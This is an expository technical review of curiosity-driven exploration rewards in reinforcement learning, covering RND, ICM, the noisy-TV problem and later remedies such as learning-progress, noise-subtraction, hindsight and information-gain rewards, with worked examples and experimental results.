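| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | -3 | 6,464 |

RND had its largest successes in two of the six games and gained nothing in Solaris or Pitfall!. Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to collect keys and cross many dangerous rooms, was famously difficult for reinforcement learning agents, but one RND run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. Even without the game's score, the RND agent consistently found more than half of the rooms.

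The agent still could not plan over long periods. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for the last two. Burda and colleagues found that the agent did this only rarely and by accident, because its reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the points it lost by leaving the easy doors shut.

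### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Until 2018, researchers had mostly used curiosity to help with a task or tested it alone in a few games. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents never received the score, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

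The researchers rewarded the agent with the surprise of the next observation's features, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, measured as a squared distance like ICM's. They mainly varied $\phi$. They wanted features that are compact, contain everything important and don't change during training, because changing features also change the reward. None of their four choices was sure to meet all three conditions.

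| Features | What they leave out | Do they change during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Nothing | No | Poor in every environment |
| A fixed random network | Whatever the network happens to lose | No | More points than random play in 70% of Atari games |
| A variational autoencoder | Some detail, though noise may remain | Yes | No better than the random or inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |
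| Inverse dynamics, as in ICM | Whatever doesn't reveal the action | Yes | More points than random play in 75% of Atari games |

The two percentages compare the agents with one that presses buttons at random. Over most of training, rather than in the headline comparison, they were about 71% for inverse-dynamics features and 67% for random ones. Random play is a low bar, but the agents were not trained on the score, and in some games they came close to agents that were. The two kinds of features were nearly equal in the Atari games, with inverse dynamics ahead in 55% of them. In Mario, however, only the inverse-dynamics features helped when an agent moved from a daytime level to a nighttime one.

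The agents also learned things that the score doesn't measure. In Pong, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they hit a limit in the game's emulator, which began cycling the background through random colours and stopped responding. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. In Mario, the agent reached 11 levels when it trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128.

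In other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues say this happens when points have little to do with exploring or the agent explores poorly.

Their explanation for the successes is that people designed the games. A designer wants players to keep going, so new scenes, enemies and puzzles appear as the player makes progress. Seeking novelty therefore often earns points. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each brick knocked out scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict.

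This account is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. A direct test would need environments that weren't designed for a player, and the researchers had trouble measuring success in those. For example, the walking robot's official score measures progress along a track, but a curious robot can go in any direction. As with the surprise-minimizer's success in Tetris, the results depend on how well the chosen environments fit the reward.

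### Why a curious agent avoids dying

Reinforcement learning agents normally receive a signal when an episode ends, and they count no reward after it. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it reveals much of the task. An agent that gets one point for every step it is alive will learn to play Breakout well without curiosity, because it has to hit the ball to stay alive. Any intrinsic reward that is always positive, such as prediction error, has the same effect.

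Without the end-of-episode signal, death is an ordinary transition to the start of the game, and the agent's return includes the rewards of the next life. Death then lowers the return only if the start of the game gives less prediction-error reward than the place where the agent died. It usually does, because the agent has seen the start more often than anything else and predicts it well.

Suppose the agent has reached a part of the game that gives a curiosity reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it survives, its return is 100. If it dies and play continues from the start, it must spend 50 steps in familiar areas, at 0.1 per step, before it gets back. Its return is then about 64, so dying reduces its return by about 36. If the episode ended at death, the agent would lose the full 100, regardless of how much curiosity reward the start gives. If play continued and the start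 also gave 1 per step, the agent would lose nothing by dying.

Losing less return after a game over also makes the agent take more risks. Suppose a jump leads to a secret room worth 2 per step, or 200 in total, but succeeds only 40% of the time. If the return stops at death, the jump is worth 80, less than the 100 from staying put. If the return continues, a failed jump still leaves 64, and the jump is worth about 119. Burda and colleagues make this argument for RND with a similar example of a human player, and their experiments support it. In Montezuma's Revenge without the score, agents whose return continued after a game over explored more rooms than agents whose return stopped.

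Pathak and colleagues had explained Mario's skill with enemies in much the same way, since a player who dies early sees only a small part of the game. In both cases the agent learns to survive because of the consequences of dying. In Berseth and colleagues' version of Tetris, where a full board emptied and play went on, curiosity did not teach agents to keep the board clear.

An agent that avoids death can still seek out danger. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates or got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments remained novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had experienced them less often than safe ones.

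### What exactly goes wrong with a noisy television

The noisy-TV problem is that an agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to a source of randomness it can keep returning to. Even with a perfect model, an agent rewarded for surprise receives an average reward of $H(S' \mid s,a)$, the entropy of the transition, at every step. This is why the agent in the example with the wall and the lever stayed at the television.

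Agents that use a squared distance, including ICM, have the same problem in a slightly different form. The best prediction is then the average of the possible outcomes, and the error that remains is their variance, added up over all the features:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(s') - \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}\big(\phi_i(s')\big).$$

Variance depends on how different the outcomes look as well as how many there are. Suppose a screen of 100 pixels turns all black or all white at random. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a variance of 0.25, so the reward is 25 per step, although the screen has only 1 bit of entropy. A screen on which three pixels flicker independently has 3 bits of entropy but a reward of only 0.75, so it distracts the agent less.

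In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) describe the problem using the value of information, which they define as how much more return an ideal learner could expect given what it has seen than it could at the beginning. Seeing an empty section of a maze has value because it narrows the search for the exit. Watching television gives the agent new information, but this has no value if it won't help the agent get reward later. Prediction error still gives a high reward for watching. They see a surprise-minimizing agent that stays facing a blank wall as a related failure, because it avoids unpredictable things that were never dangerous.

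### A television in a maze

In the 54-environment study, Burda and colleagues didn't notice the noisy-TV problem in any of the games, so they set up a nine-room maze to show it. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets one point for reaching it. It can move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal in any run, while agents that were also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

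The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent another action, which changed the channel at random. They trained agents with inverse-dynamics features and agents with random features, each with and without the television, and tracked their task reward during training. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but with long enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

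This experiment supports a narrower claim than the thought experiment makes. The agent wasted much of its time on the television but did not always stay there forever, possibly because it was also earning the task reward. An agent that wanders to the goal even occasionally can learn that the goal is worth more than the television. An agent with no task reward would have no incentive to leave.

The noisy-TV problem also appeared in an ordinary game a few months later. While testing RND, Burda and colleagues noticed that the agent rewarded for forward prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge went back and forth between two rooms. They were using "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. At the edge of a room, the agent therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. The two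 rooms look completely different, so its prediction error stayed high. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

### When the agent holds the remote control

ICM ignored white noise over 40% of the screen, but its features failed in the maze because the noise there, unlike the white noise, depends on the agent's action.

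The inverse model can detect that the agent changed the channel only if the encoder, which describes one state at a time, gives the old and new pictures different descriptions. Suppose a button press brings up one of eight equally likely images, and no other action affects the screen. If the features record only whether the image is bright or dark, with four images of each kind, the description will change after half of the presses. If they record exactly which image it is, the description will change after seven presses in eight. Features that are better for recognizing the action therefore also describe the image in more detail. But the forward model has to predict those features, and its uncertainty grows from 1 bit to 3.

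In principle, the encoder could avoid this problem by learning a feature that records only that the picture has just changed, since both studies give the agent several recent frames at once. The forward model could predict this feature perfectly from the button press. But the encoder learns only from the inverse model's errors, so nothing in its training favors such a feature over a description of the image itself.

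Inverse dynamics protects an agent from noise it can't influence, but not from noise it causes. It may even make that noise more noticeable by training the features to represent it. Agents often cause such noise, for example by throwing dice, stirring up dust or talking to people. An agent can't ignore every result of its actions that it fails to predict, because some, such as how a new object moves when pushed, are learnable and worth learning.

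### Deterministic worlds that look random

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a limited view of the world can trap a prediction-error agent just as randomness in the environment can, because any outcome the agent can't predict looks like noise to it.

Suppose a television repeats four pictures in a fixed order, A, B, A, C. A model that sees only the current picture will learn that A always follows B and C. After A, however, it can do no better than give B and C equal probability. Its surprise will average half a bit per step forever, although nothing in the broadcast is random. If the model could also remember the previous picture, its surprise would fall to zero.

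The same applies to a model that has the information but can't use it. A program that produces "random" numbers by a fixed formula is predictable in principle, but a small neural network won't discover the formula. An agent may therefore keep watching something that a better model would have learned to predict. A larger model helps in these cases but not with a fair coin, and the agent can't tell from the size of its current error whether a larger model would help.

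RND avoids most of this because its predictor doesn't have to predict what will happen next. In the example, it only has to learn the target's output for three pictures, and their order doesn't matter.

### Which methods fail in recent tests

Two groups have recently tested these rewards against noise. Both were also proposing their own remedies, which leaves some doubt about how carefully they tuned the older methods. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish noise already in the scene from noise the agent triggers, as with the remote control. Most of the methods they tested performed worse with the second kind.

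One of their tests used MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers added an extra control. When the agent sets it above zero, the car freezes and the agent observes random numbers instead of the car's true position and speed. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited in training, averaged over five runs.

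| Reward based on | Cells visited without the noise control | With it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features (as in ICM) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| A learned distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Distance from states already seen in the episode (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
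| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |

Inverse-dynamics curiosity had by far the largest drop, as expected from the argument about the remote control, going from among the best methods without the noise to the worst with it. RND dropped less, but it explored less than half of the cells even without the noise. Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards learning progress, dropped by only 12.4%.

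In three-dimensional mazes and Atari games, the agent's view was replaced with a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. The older methods again performed worse with this noise. EME had the highest score of any method in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero in the noisy version.

Bhaskara and Wang used a much simpler world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has its own fixed pattern, which a model can learn. In the right half, the pattern is new and random on each visit. The agent starts on the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well its model predicted the patterns on the left, averaging the results over five runs.

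The agent rewarded for raw prediction error, Schmidhuber's original reward, ended with an average error of 7.11. Predicting grey for every pixel would give $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}$, or about 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful about the learnable half. Within the first few thousand steps it had moved into the random half and stayed there. An agent that moved at random did far better, with an error of 2.35, while one rewarded for visiting rarely visited cells got 5.59.

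The test left out ICM because Bhaskara and Wang compared rewards with the representation held fixed. It included two versions of RND. The version whose networks received the agent's row and column had a final error of 2.22, slightly better than random movement, while the version that received the pixels had an error of 6.84, almost as bad as raw prediction error. The 200 random pixels have $2^{200}$ possible patterns, so the agent practically never sees the same one twice, and each visit to the random half looks new. The number of possible patterns may also explain why noise hurt RND less in MountainCar, where the noise was only two numbers and the predictor could learn their whole range. A robot that sees through a camera has the same problem as the agent that received the pixels, unless it also receives its location.

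## Rewarding what is learned instead of what is unpredictable

A curious agent would resist noise if it were rewarded only for the prediction error that more experience would remove. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate this reducible error. The television and lever from the first section illustrate how these methods differ. The television shows one of eight equally likely images at each step, and the lever lights a lamp whose colour is fixed but initially unknown.

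### Measuring the information directly

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for how far an observation shifts its beliefs about the dynamics $\theta$:

$$r_t = D_{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t, s_{t+1})\,\Vert\,p(\theta \mid h_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history so far. On average this equals the information gain $I(S';\theta)$. As in the first section, the first pull of the lever brings 1 bit, and a television whose odds the agent already knows brings nothing.

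A new agent does not know the odds, so suppose it starts by treating every possible set of odds as equally likely. The first image then gives it about 0.52 bits of information about the odds on average. After 80 images, ten of each kind, the next gives about 0.056 bits. So the agent pulls the lever first, then watches television for a while as the reward shrinks. This is reasonable, since the odds can be learned.

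Measuring what the agent learns takes a lot of computation because the agent needs a probability distribution over all the dynamics it considers possible and has to update it after each observation. The usual tools, according to Hou and colleagues, are Gaussian processes (probability distributions over whole functions) and neural networks with a distribution over their weights, as in the 2016 method VIME. They consider both too computationally demanding to scale easily to images or robots.

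Information gain, even when calculated exactly, doesn't measure whether the information is useful. If the television played a long recorded film instead of random images, each new frame would be a fixed fact the agent could learn. An agent rewarded for information gain might watch to the end before it tried the lever.

### Letting several models disagree

A cheaper approach is to train several models on the agent's experience and reward it where their predictions differ:

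$$r_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. Before the first pull of the lever, some models predict red and others green. Afterwards they agree. For the television, each model learns to predict the average of the images, so the models eventually agree there too, even though all of them are wrong about every single image.

The models' disagreement about random noise can take a long time to fade. The television screen from the previous section has 100 pixels that turn all black or all white at random, with a total variance of 25. If each model trains on its own random selection of $n$ past images, their disagreement is about $25/n$. Suppose the lamp is a single pixel, and half the models predict 0 and half predict 1, so their disagreement is 0.25. The television then gives a higher reward than the lamp for its first hundred viewings. This may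 partly explain why the ensemble lost a third of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test when they added noise.

Training and running several models multiplies the computation needed. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) add in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that ensembles are hard to scale to larger networks and that their models often settle on the same outputs too early. If all the models make the same mistake, the reward disappears even though there is still something to learn.

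### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's own remedy of 1991 was to reward improvement. Bhaskara and Wang write its simplest version as the drop in prediction error after one training step on the transition the agent has just seen:

$$r_t = E_t^{\text{before}} - E_t^{\text{after}}.$$

The first term is the model's error before the training step, and the second is its error afterwards. Both are measured on the same outcome, so the agent doesn't need to try the action again.

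The weakness is that training on a random image makes that image look more likely, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Suppose the agent measures error as surprise and predicts by counting, with one added to each count. The rewards compare with true information gain as follows.

| Observation | Information gain, on average | One-step progress, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, first pull | 1 bit | 1 bit |
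| Television, first image | 0.52 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Television, after ten of each image | 0.056 bits | 0.109 bits |

For the lever, the agent knows that the colour is fixed, so one pull is enough to learn it. The progress reward for the television is too high, but it fades. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, when outcomes depend on the action but not on the current state, this kind of progress reward is on average at least as large as the information gain, and that the excess goes to zero with experience.

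Learning progress is a noisier signal when the model is a neural network trained in small steps. In Bhaskara and Wang's half-random grid, the one-step progress agent ended with an error of 2.94 on the learnable half. This was far better than the agent rewarded for raw prediction error, but worse than random movement, which gave 2.35.

Hou and colleagues' *Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM) tries to remove this noise. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and a second network, the error model $g$, predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the difference between that expected old error and the actual new one:

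$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the current mean squared error. At the television, $g$ learns the average error, and the new errors scatter around the same average, so the reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative but averages zero. At the lever, the agent gets its reward only when it returns. The first pull supplies the data, the update improves the model, and the second pull shows that the error has fallen. The method therefore doesn't reward going somewhere new until the agent has gone back.

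Hou and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two transitions gets the larger reward. The proof also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, whereas a television adds noise in only one part of the environment.

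Their tests are broader than the theory:

- **Digits.** A handwritten 0 is always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts estimated noise (AMA) took about 400 steps and in the meantime rewarded the two kinds differently. EDT, which rewards distance from states seen earlier in the episode, kept rewarding the random digits more.
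- **A three-room maze.** With 2,176 reachable states and ten runs per method, LPM visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. It had the best coverage in both cases. Without noise, EDT did slightly better, with 1,276 against about 1,269.
- **MountainCar.** With the noise control, LPM covered 67.0% of the cells, six points more than the ensemble. LPM's standard deviation over five runs was 14.6 points, so this difference could easily be chance. Without noise, LPM covered 76.5%, well behind the ensemble.
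- **Atari.** LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons, and lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge it began to score well within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed at least 40 million.

LPM's main advantage is its stability under noise. It needs two networks, about the same cost as AMA and less than an ensemble.

### Subtracting the noise

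Another way to find the removable error is to estimate the noise and take it away. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, introduced AMA, whose model predicts both the next state $\hat s$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each of the $D$ numbers in it. The reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(s_j-\hat s_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big].$$

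The model learns the variance by minimizing, for each number, essentially

$$\frac{(s_j-\hat s_j)^2}{2\hat\sigma_j^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma_j^2.$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the penalty for an error, but the second term grows with the variance. When $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average remaining squared error. The flashing screen then has a squared error of 25 and a predicted variance of 25, so with $\eta=1$ its average reward is zero. The lever gives a reward at first, unless the model already predicts a high variance there.

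The agents' resistance to noise may come partly from settings that deliberately bias them against it. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers used $\eta=2$, which on average penalizes an agent for watching noise that its model estimates correctly. In grid mazes they used $\lambda=0.1$, which by the formula makes the best predicted variance ten times the real one, though they also set negative rewards to zero. The bias could also discourage agents from exploring things that are learnable but still hard to predict.

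In mazes of four and six rooms, one useless action filled about half the agent's view with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states as a result, but the noise had almost no effect on AMA. In the two video games, an extra action replaced the screen with random photographs. AMA did much better than the same pixel-based method without subtraction. RND and ICM beat AMA when there was no noise, but both were vulnerable to the photographs.

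Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method, AMA, isn't guaranteed to remove only noise, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in places unlike those it has trained on. This is a problem because an exploration method should reach those places. It may also explain why AMA visited only a third of the cells in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test even without noise.

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic, published in April 2026, learns the amount to subtract with a separate network. They begin with a larger goal, which is to reward each training step for reducing the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far. Calculating this at every step would be too expensive. But when they add the rewards over the whole of training without discounting, most of the terms cancel. The credit for each visit becomes the error at that visit minus the error the model will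 have on the same transition at the end of training. The reward is therefore

$$r_t = E_t^{\text{before}} - \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $E_t^{\text{before}}$ is again the model's error before the training step and the critic $\phi$ estimates that final error. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so the critic trains on the model's error just after each update.

The final error at a random cell is about 7.07. The critic's estimate came within 5% of that by step 400, long before the model had learned the predictable half of the grid, because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. The agent with the critic reached an error of 1.86, lower than random movement and the best older method, RND with the agent's location. Its error fell below 3 at step 13,400, and RND's did so at step 21,700. In the last 5,000 steps, it spent 70.9% of its time in the predictable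 half, compared with 42.6% for the random agent. An agent given the true noise level did better, reaching an error of 1.74 and spending 95.3% of its time there.

An improvement of about 21% over random movement is modest, but random movement is a strong baseline in an open grid where the agent starts on the border of the learnable half. The model received the agent's row and column, which helped the critic learn which places were noisy without having to recognize noise in an image. The comparison did not include an ensemble, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything more complex.

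Curiosity-Critic subtracts any error that the current model can't remove, whether or not it comes from chance. In the broadcast that repeats A, B, A, C, a model that remembers nothing before the current letter will always have an average of half a bit of surprise per letter. The critic would learn to predict this error, so the agent would lose its reward for watching and leave. That saves time if the model can't be improved, but the agent also misses a pattern that a better model could learn.

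### Explaining the noise afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues give the example of an agent that bets on a die landing on six and loses. The agent couldn't have predicted the loss, but if it understands the game, it can fully explain it afterwards by inferring that the die landed on a number from one to five. The researchers therefore reward an agent for what it still can't explain after the event.

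A generator network looks at the state, action and outcome and produces a summary $z$ of whatever was unpredictable. A second network $f$ reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and $z$. The reward is the average of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t,z)\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(z)}.$$

The second term penalizes the model when $z$ depends on the state and the action, so that $z$ can contain only what they don't predict. Without this penalty, $z$ could copy the outcome, which would make everything look explained.

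At the television, $z$ can record which of the eight images appeared. The reconstruction is then exact, $z$ is independent of the agent's action, and the reward goes to zero. The same is possible in principle with a remote control, because $z$ can stand for the image that a press would bring up, whether or not the agent presses. At the lever, $z$ can't record "red" only when the agent pulls, because it would then depend on the action, so the reward lasts until $f$ has learned the colour. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a small enough $\lambda$, the reward is at least the divergence between the true dynamics and the model. If the networks can represent the true dynamics, the reward disappears when they have learned them.

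The method needs three extra networks. One of them estimates the second term and is trained against the other two. With a limited batch of data, its estimate tends to be too low, so some predictable information can end up in $z$. The agent then gets too little reward for things it could learn.

Jarrett and colleagues added their hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, which rewards errors in predicting a learned summary of future observations. In a small maze, with three runs per method, both versions reached all four checkpoints when there was no noise. When doing nothing added random pixels to the view, BYOL-Explore did nothing endlessly, while the hindsight version explored as well as before. Sticky actions in Montezuma's Revenge had trapped Burda and colleagues' forward-prediction agent between two rooms. In that setting, without the game's score, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost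 at once, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well.

Their results in another Atari game, Bank Heist, are harder to interpret, because a high score there is poor evidence that an agent has escaped the noise. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which reappear in random places whenever the car leaves and comes back. Jarrett and colleagues used the score to measure exploration, and hindsight improved it greatly. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that an ICM agent stuck driving in and out of a maze while dropping dynamite scored very well, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When they subtracted the estimated noise, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse.

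### Paying the bonus back

Lidayan and colleagues take another approach, changing how the agent receives the bonus so that even a poor measure of learning can't alter which behavior is best. They choose a function $\phi$ of the agent's history, such as the number of different states visited, and pay

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the information gained so far and the discount factor is 0.99. The first pull of the lever raises $\phi$ from 0 to 1 and gives the agent a bonus of 0.99. At every later step $\phi$ stays at 1, so the agent gets a penalty of 0.01. The discounted penalties add up to 0.99, which cancels the bonus. An agent that never pulls the lever also gets a total of zero, so the bonus can't make any behavior better or worse overall. It only rewards some useful steps earlier, which helps the agent discover a distant task reward.

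An agent that planned perfectly and received only $F$ would therefore be indifferent between all behaviors. Unlike the other methods in this section, this one can't drive an agent without a task reward.

Subtracting the bonus later works without further conditions if the agent takes its whole history into account. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so the agent can't connect a penalty now with television it watched long ago. For such agents, Lidayan and colleagues therefore require that $\phi$ never decrease and have an upper limit. Such a $\phi$ eventually stops growing, after which every action receives the same penalty. They tested a bonus of this kind in Mountain Car and report that it improved exploration without diverting the agent from the task.

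The limit doesn't stop the agent from using up its bonus on the television. If $\phi$ is the total surprise so far, capped at 300 bits, the agent reaches the cap after 100 images. It will not watch forever, but it may have no bonus left for the lever.

### A sequence model as the judge of progress

Most of these rewards need a model that trains while the agent explores, which is slow. In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether in-context learning could replace this training. A sequence model, such as the transformers behind language models, can improve its predictions by reading more of a history, without changing its weights. The researchers train such a model on many environments drawn from a known distribution, then freeze it and use its predictions to reward an exploring agent.

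Their proposed reward measures how much an observation helps the model to predict everything that comes later in the episode:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\Big[\log p(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log p(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'} \text{ without } s_t)\Big].$$

The agent earns a reward for the first pull of the lever only if it pulls again, because otherwise nothing later in the episode depends on the colour. If it does pull again, the model predicts the second colour with certainty when the history includes the first pull, but gives each colour a probability of 1/2 when it doesn't, so the first pull earns 1 bit.

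The agent gets no reward from the television if each image is independent of the last. But suppose a button brings up one of eight images at random, which then stays on the screen until the next press. If the agent pauses after a press, a model that has seen the image can predict the next observation, while a model that hasn't can only guess among eight. The agent would earn 3 bits for each press followed by a pause, although it learned nothing about how the television works.

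Elmoznino and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable in general. For any reward that combines a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities, there is an environment in which the average reward differs from the information gain. When each outcome depends on the action and the hidden rules but not on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments, the new reward never exceeds the information gain on average, and it approaches the information gain as the rest of the episode gets longer.

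They tested the rewards in three tasks of this simpler kind:

| Task | What the agent has to learn | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Function estimation | An unknown function over a square, one measurement at a time | Measurements are noisy in a fixed checkerboard of areas |
| Mastermind | A secret code of coloured pegs | One colour turns into a random colour before the feedback |
| Alchemy | Rules by which potions change stones | One kind of stone always gives a random result |

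The agents rewarded for surprise did very well in Mastermind and Alchemy without noise, but with noise they did worse than random agents in all three tasks. Agents trained with the new reward or with one-step progress did well in every noisy task. In function estimation, they matched an agent trained directly on the final test.

The frozen model had trained on random behavior, so it could become less accurate as the agent learned to choose unusual, informative actions. The researchers list this among the main obstacles to wider use. The agent also gets its reward only at the end of the episode, and the model forgets everything outside its context window. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, would call such a system curious only if it kept what it learned beyond that window. They also exclude rewards computed from a language model's own output, such as the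 confidence rewards discussed earlier, because a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond.

### Inspecting the alarm

A reward could measure learning perfectly and still lead the agent away from the most informative experience. Viteri and colleagues study this problem in the alarm environment from the first section. They assume the agent finds the best policy for its reward, so bad results can't come from poor training.

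There, the agent first chooses either to inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off for good, or to play, which keeps the display on. The alarm has a 1/2 chance of never ringing, a 1/4 chance of ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The display shows a random colour and a digit that the agent sets with its buttons. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, and the agent hears the alarm whether it chose to inspect or to play.

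To decide which choice explores better, Viteri and colleagues ask whether an agent could use its own history to imitate the history it would have had under the other choice. The inspecting agent can do this because it knows how the display works, so it can toss coins for the colours and copy the alarm signals it heard. However long the alarm stays silent, the playing agent can't tell whether it will ring later or never, so it can't imitate the inspection. If it has to guess, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of those two cases. Inspection is strictly more informative by this standard.

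Most of the rewards favor playing anyway:

- **Count-based rewards** pay more for observations that the agent has seen less often. After inspection, the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, whereas the display keeps showing four different symbols. If the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, every best policy plays.
- **Prediction-error rewards** pay for the random colours, as the first section explained.
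- **Empowerment**, which measures how strongly the agent's actions can influence a later observation, is 1 bit at each display step in play mode and zero after inspection. Every best policy plays.

Information gain does better. The table gives the average total information about the alarm at each point.

| After | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| The first observation | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The first alarm step | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
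| The second alarm step | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| The third alarm step | 1.88 bits | 1.59 bits |
| Unlimited time | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The inspecting agent has learned more at every finite time, so inspecting always gives the higher discounted information gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 1.68 bits for inspecting and 1.27 for playing. At 0.99, they are about 1.96 and 1.91. With no discount and no time limit, both choices give 2 bits, so the reward favors neither.

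Whether this tie is a failure depends on how much the unlikely cases matter. After ten steps without a ring, the playing agent puts the chance that the alarm will still ring at only 1 in 1,025. An agent that trusts its starting probabilities has lost very little. Viteri and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring the imitation to work in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after a million steps.

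They also show that how a reward measures a change of belief can affect what an agent chooses to learn. Suppose the agent can learn four random bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second (1 for each bit), so an agent maximizing it would learn only three of the bits.

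Viteri and colleagues consider a setting with finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, in which the agent gives every world a nonzero starting probability. They prove that a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total undiscounted information gain. If some available policy is at least as informative as every other, the best policies for this reward are exactly the policies with that property. The same holds for any score that is a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's final beliefs.

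The alarm falls outside the theorem because it has infinitely many possible delays. The theorem also covers only the undiscounted total. Suppose one door reveals a bit immediately, while another reveals that bit and a second one, both after 20 empty steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first door is worth 1 and the second about 0.24, so a discounted agent picks the less informative door. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses discounting, so the theorem's guarantee usually doesn't apply to practical agents.

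In some environments, no policy can learn everything. For example, if the first action reveals one of two bits and the other is then lost, the agent has to choose, and neither choice is better. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but they prove that no general algorithm can compute it. In a small planning study of 22 sets of worlds, a finite version of their approach did better than a standard belief-based reward in 18. This is weak evidence that the new score is better in practice, because they designed the presentation after looking at the cases and an earlier version of the test had produced no wins.

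### When there is nothing left to learn

If an agent starts with finitely many possible worlds, the total information it can gain about them is at most its initial uncertainty. In the alarm environment, this limit is 2 bits, however long the agent lives. By contrast, an empowerment reward in play mode gives an average of half a bit per step forever, and a surprise-minimizing reward keeps favoring a calm state for as long as the agent stays in it.

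The fading reward protects the agent from the television, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to use what it has learned. In Jarrett and colleagues' noise-free maze, the RND agents reached all four checkpoints and then lost interest when the reward ran out. A designer can then give the agent a task, which its model of the environment may help it learn quickly. Without a task, the information-gain reward gives the agent no reason to keep a door open, a machine running or a room warm.

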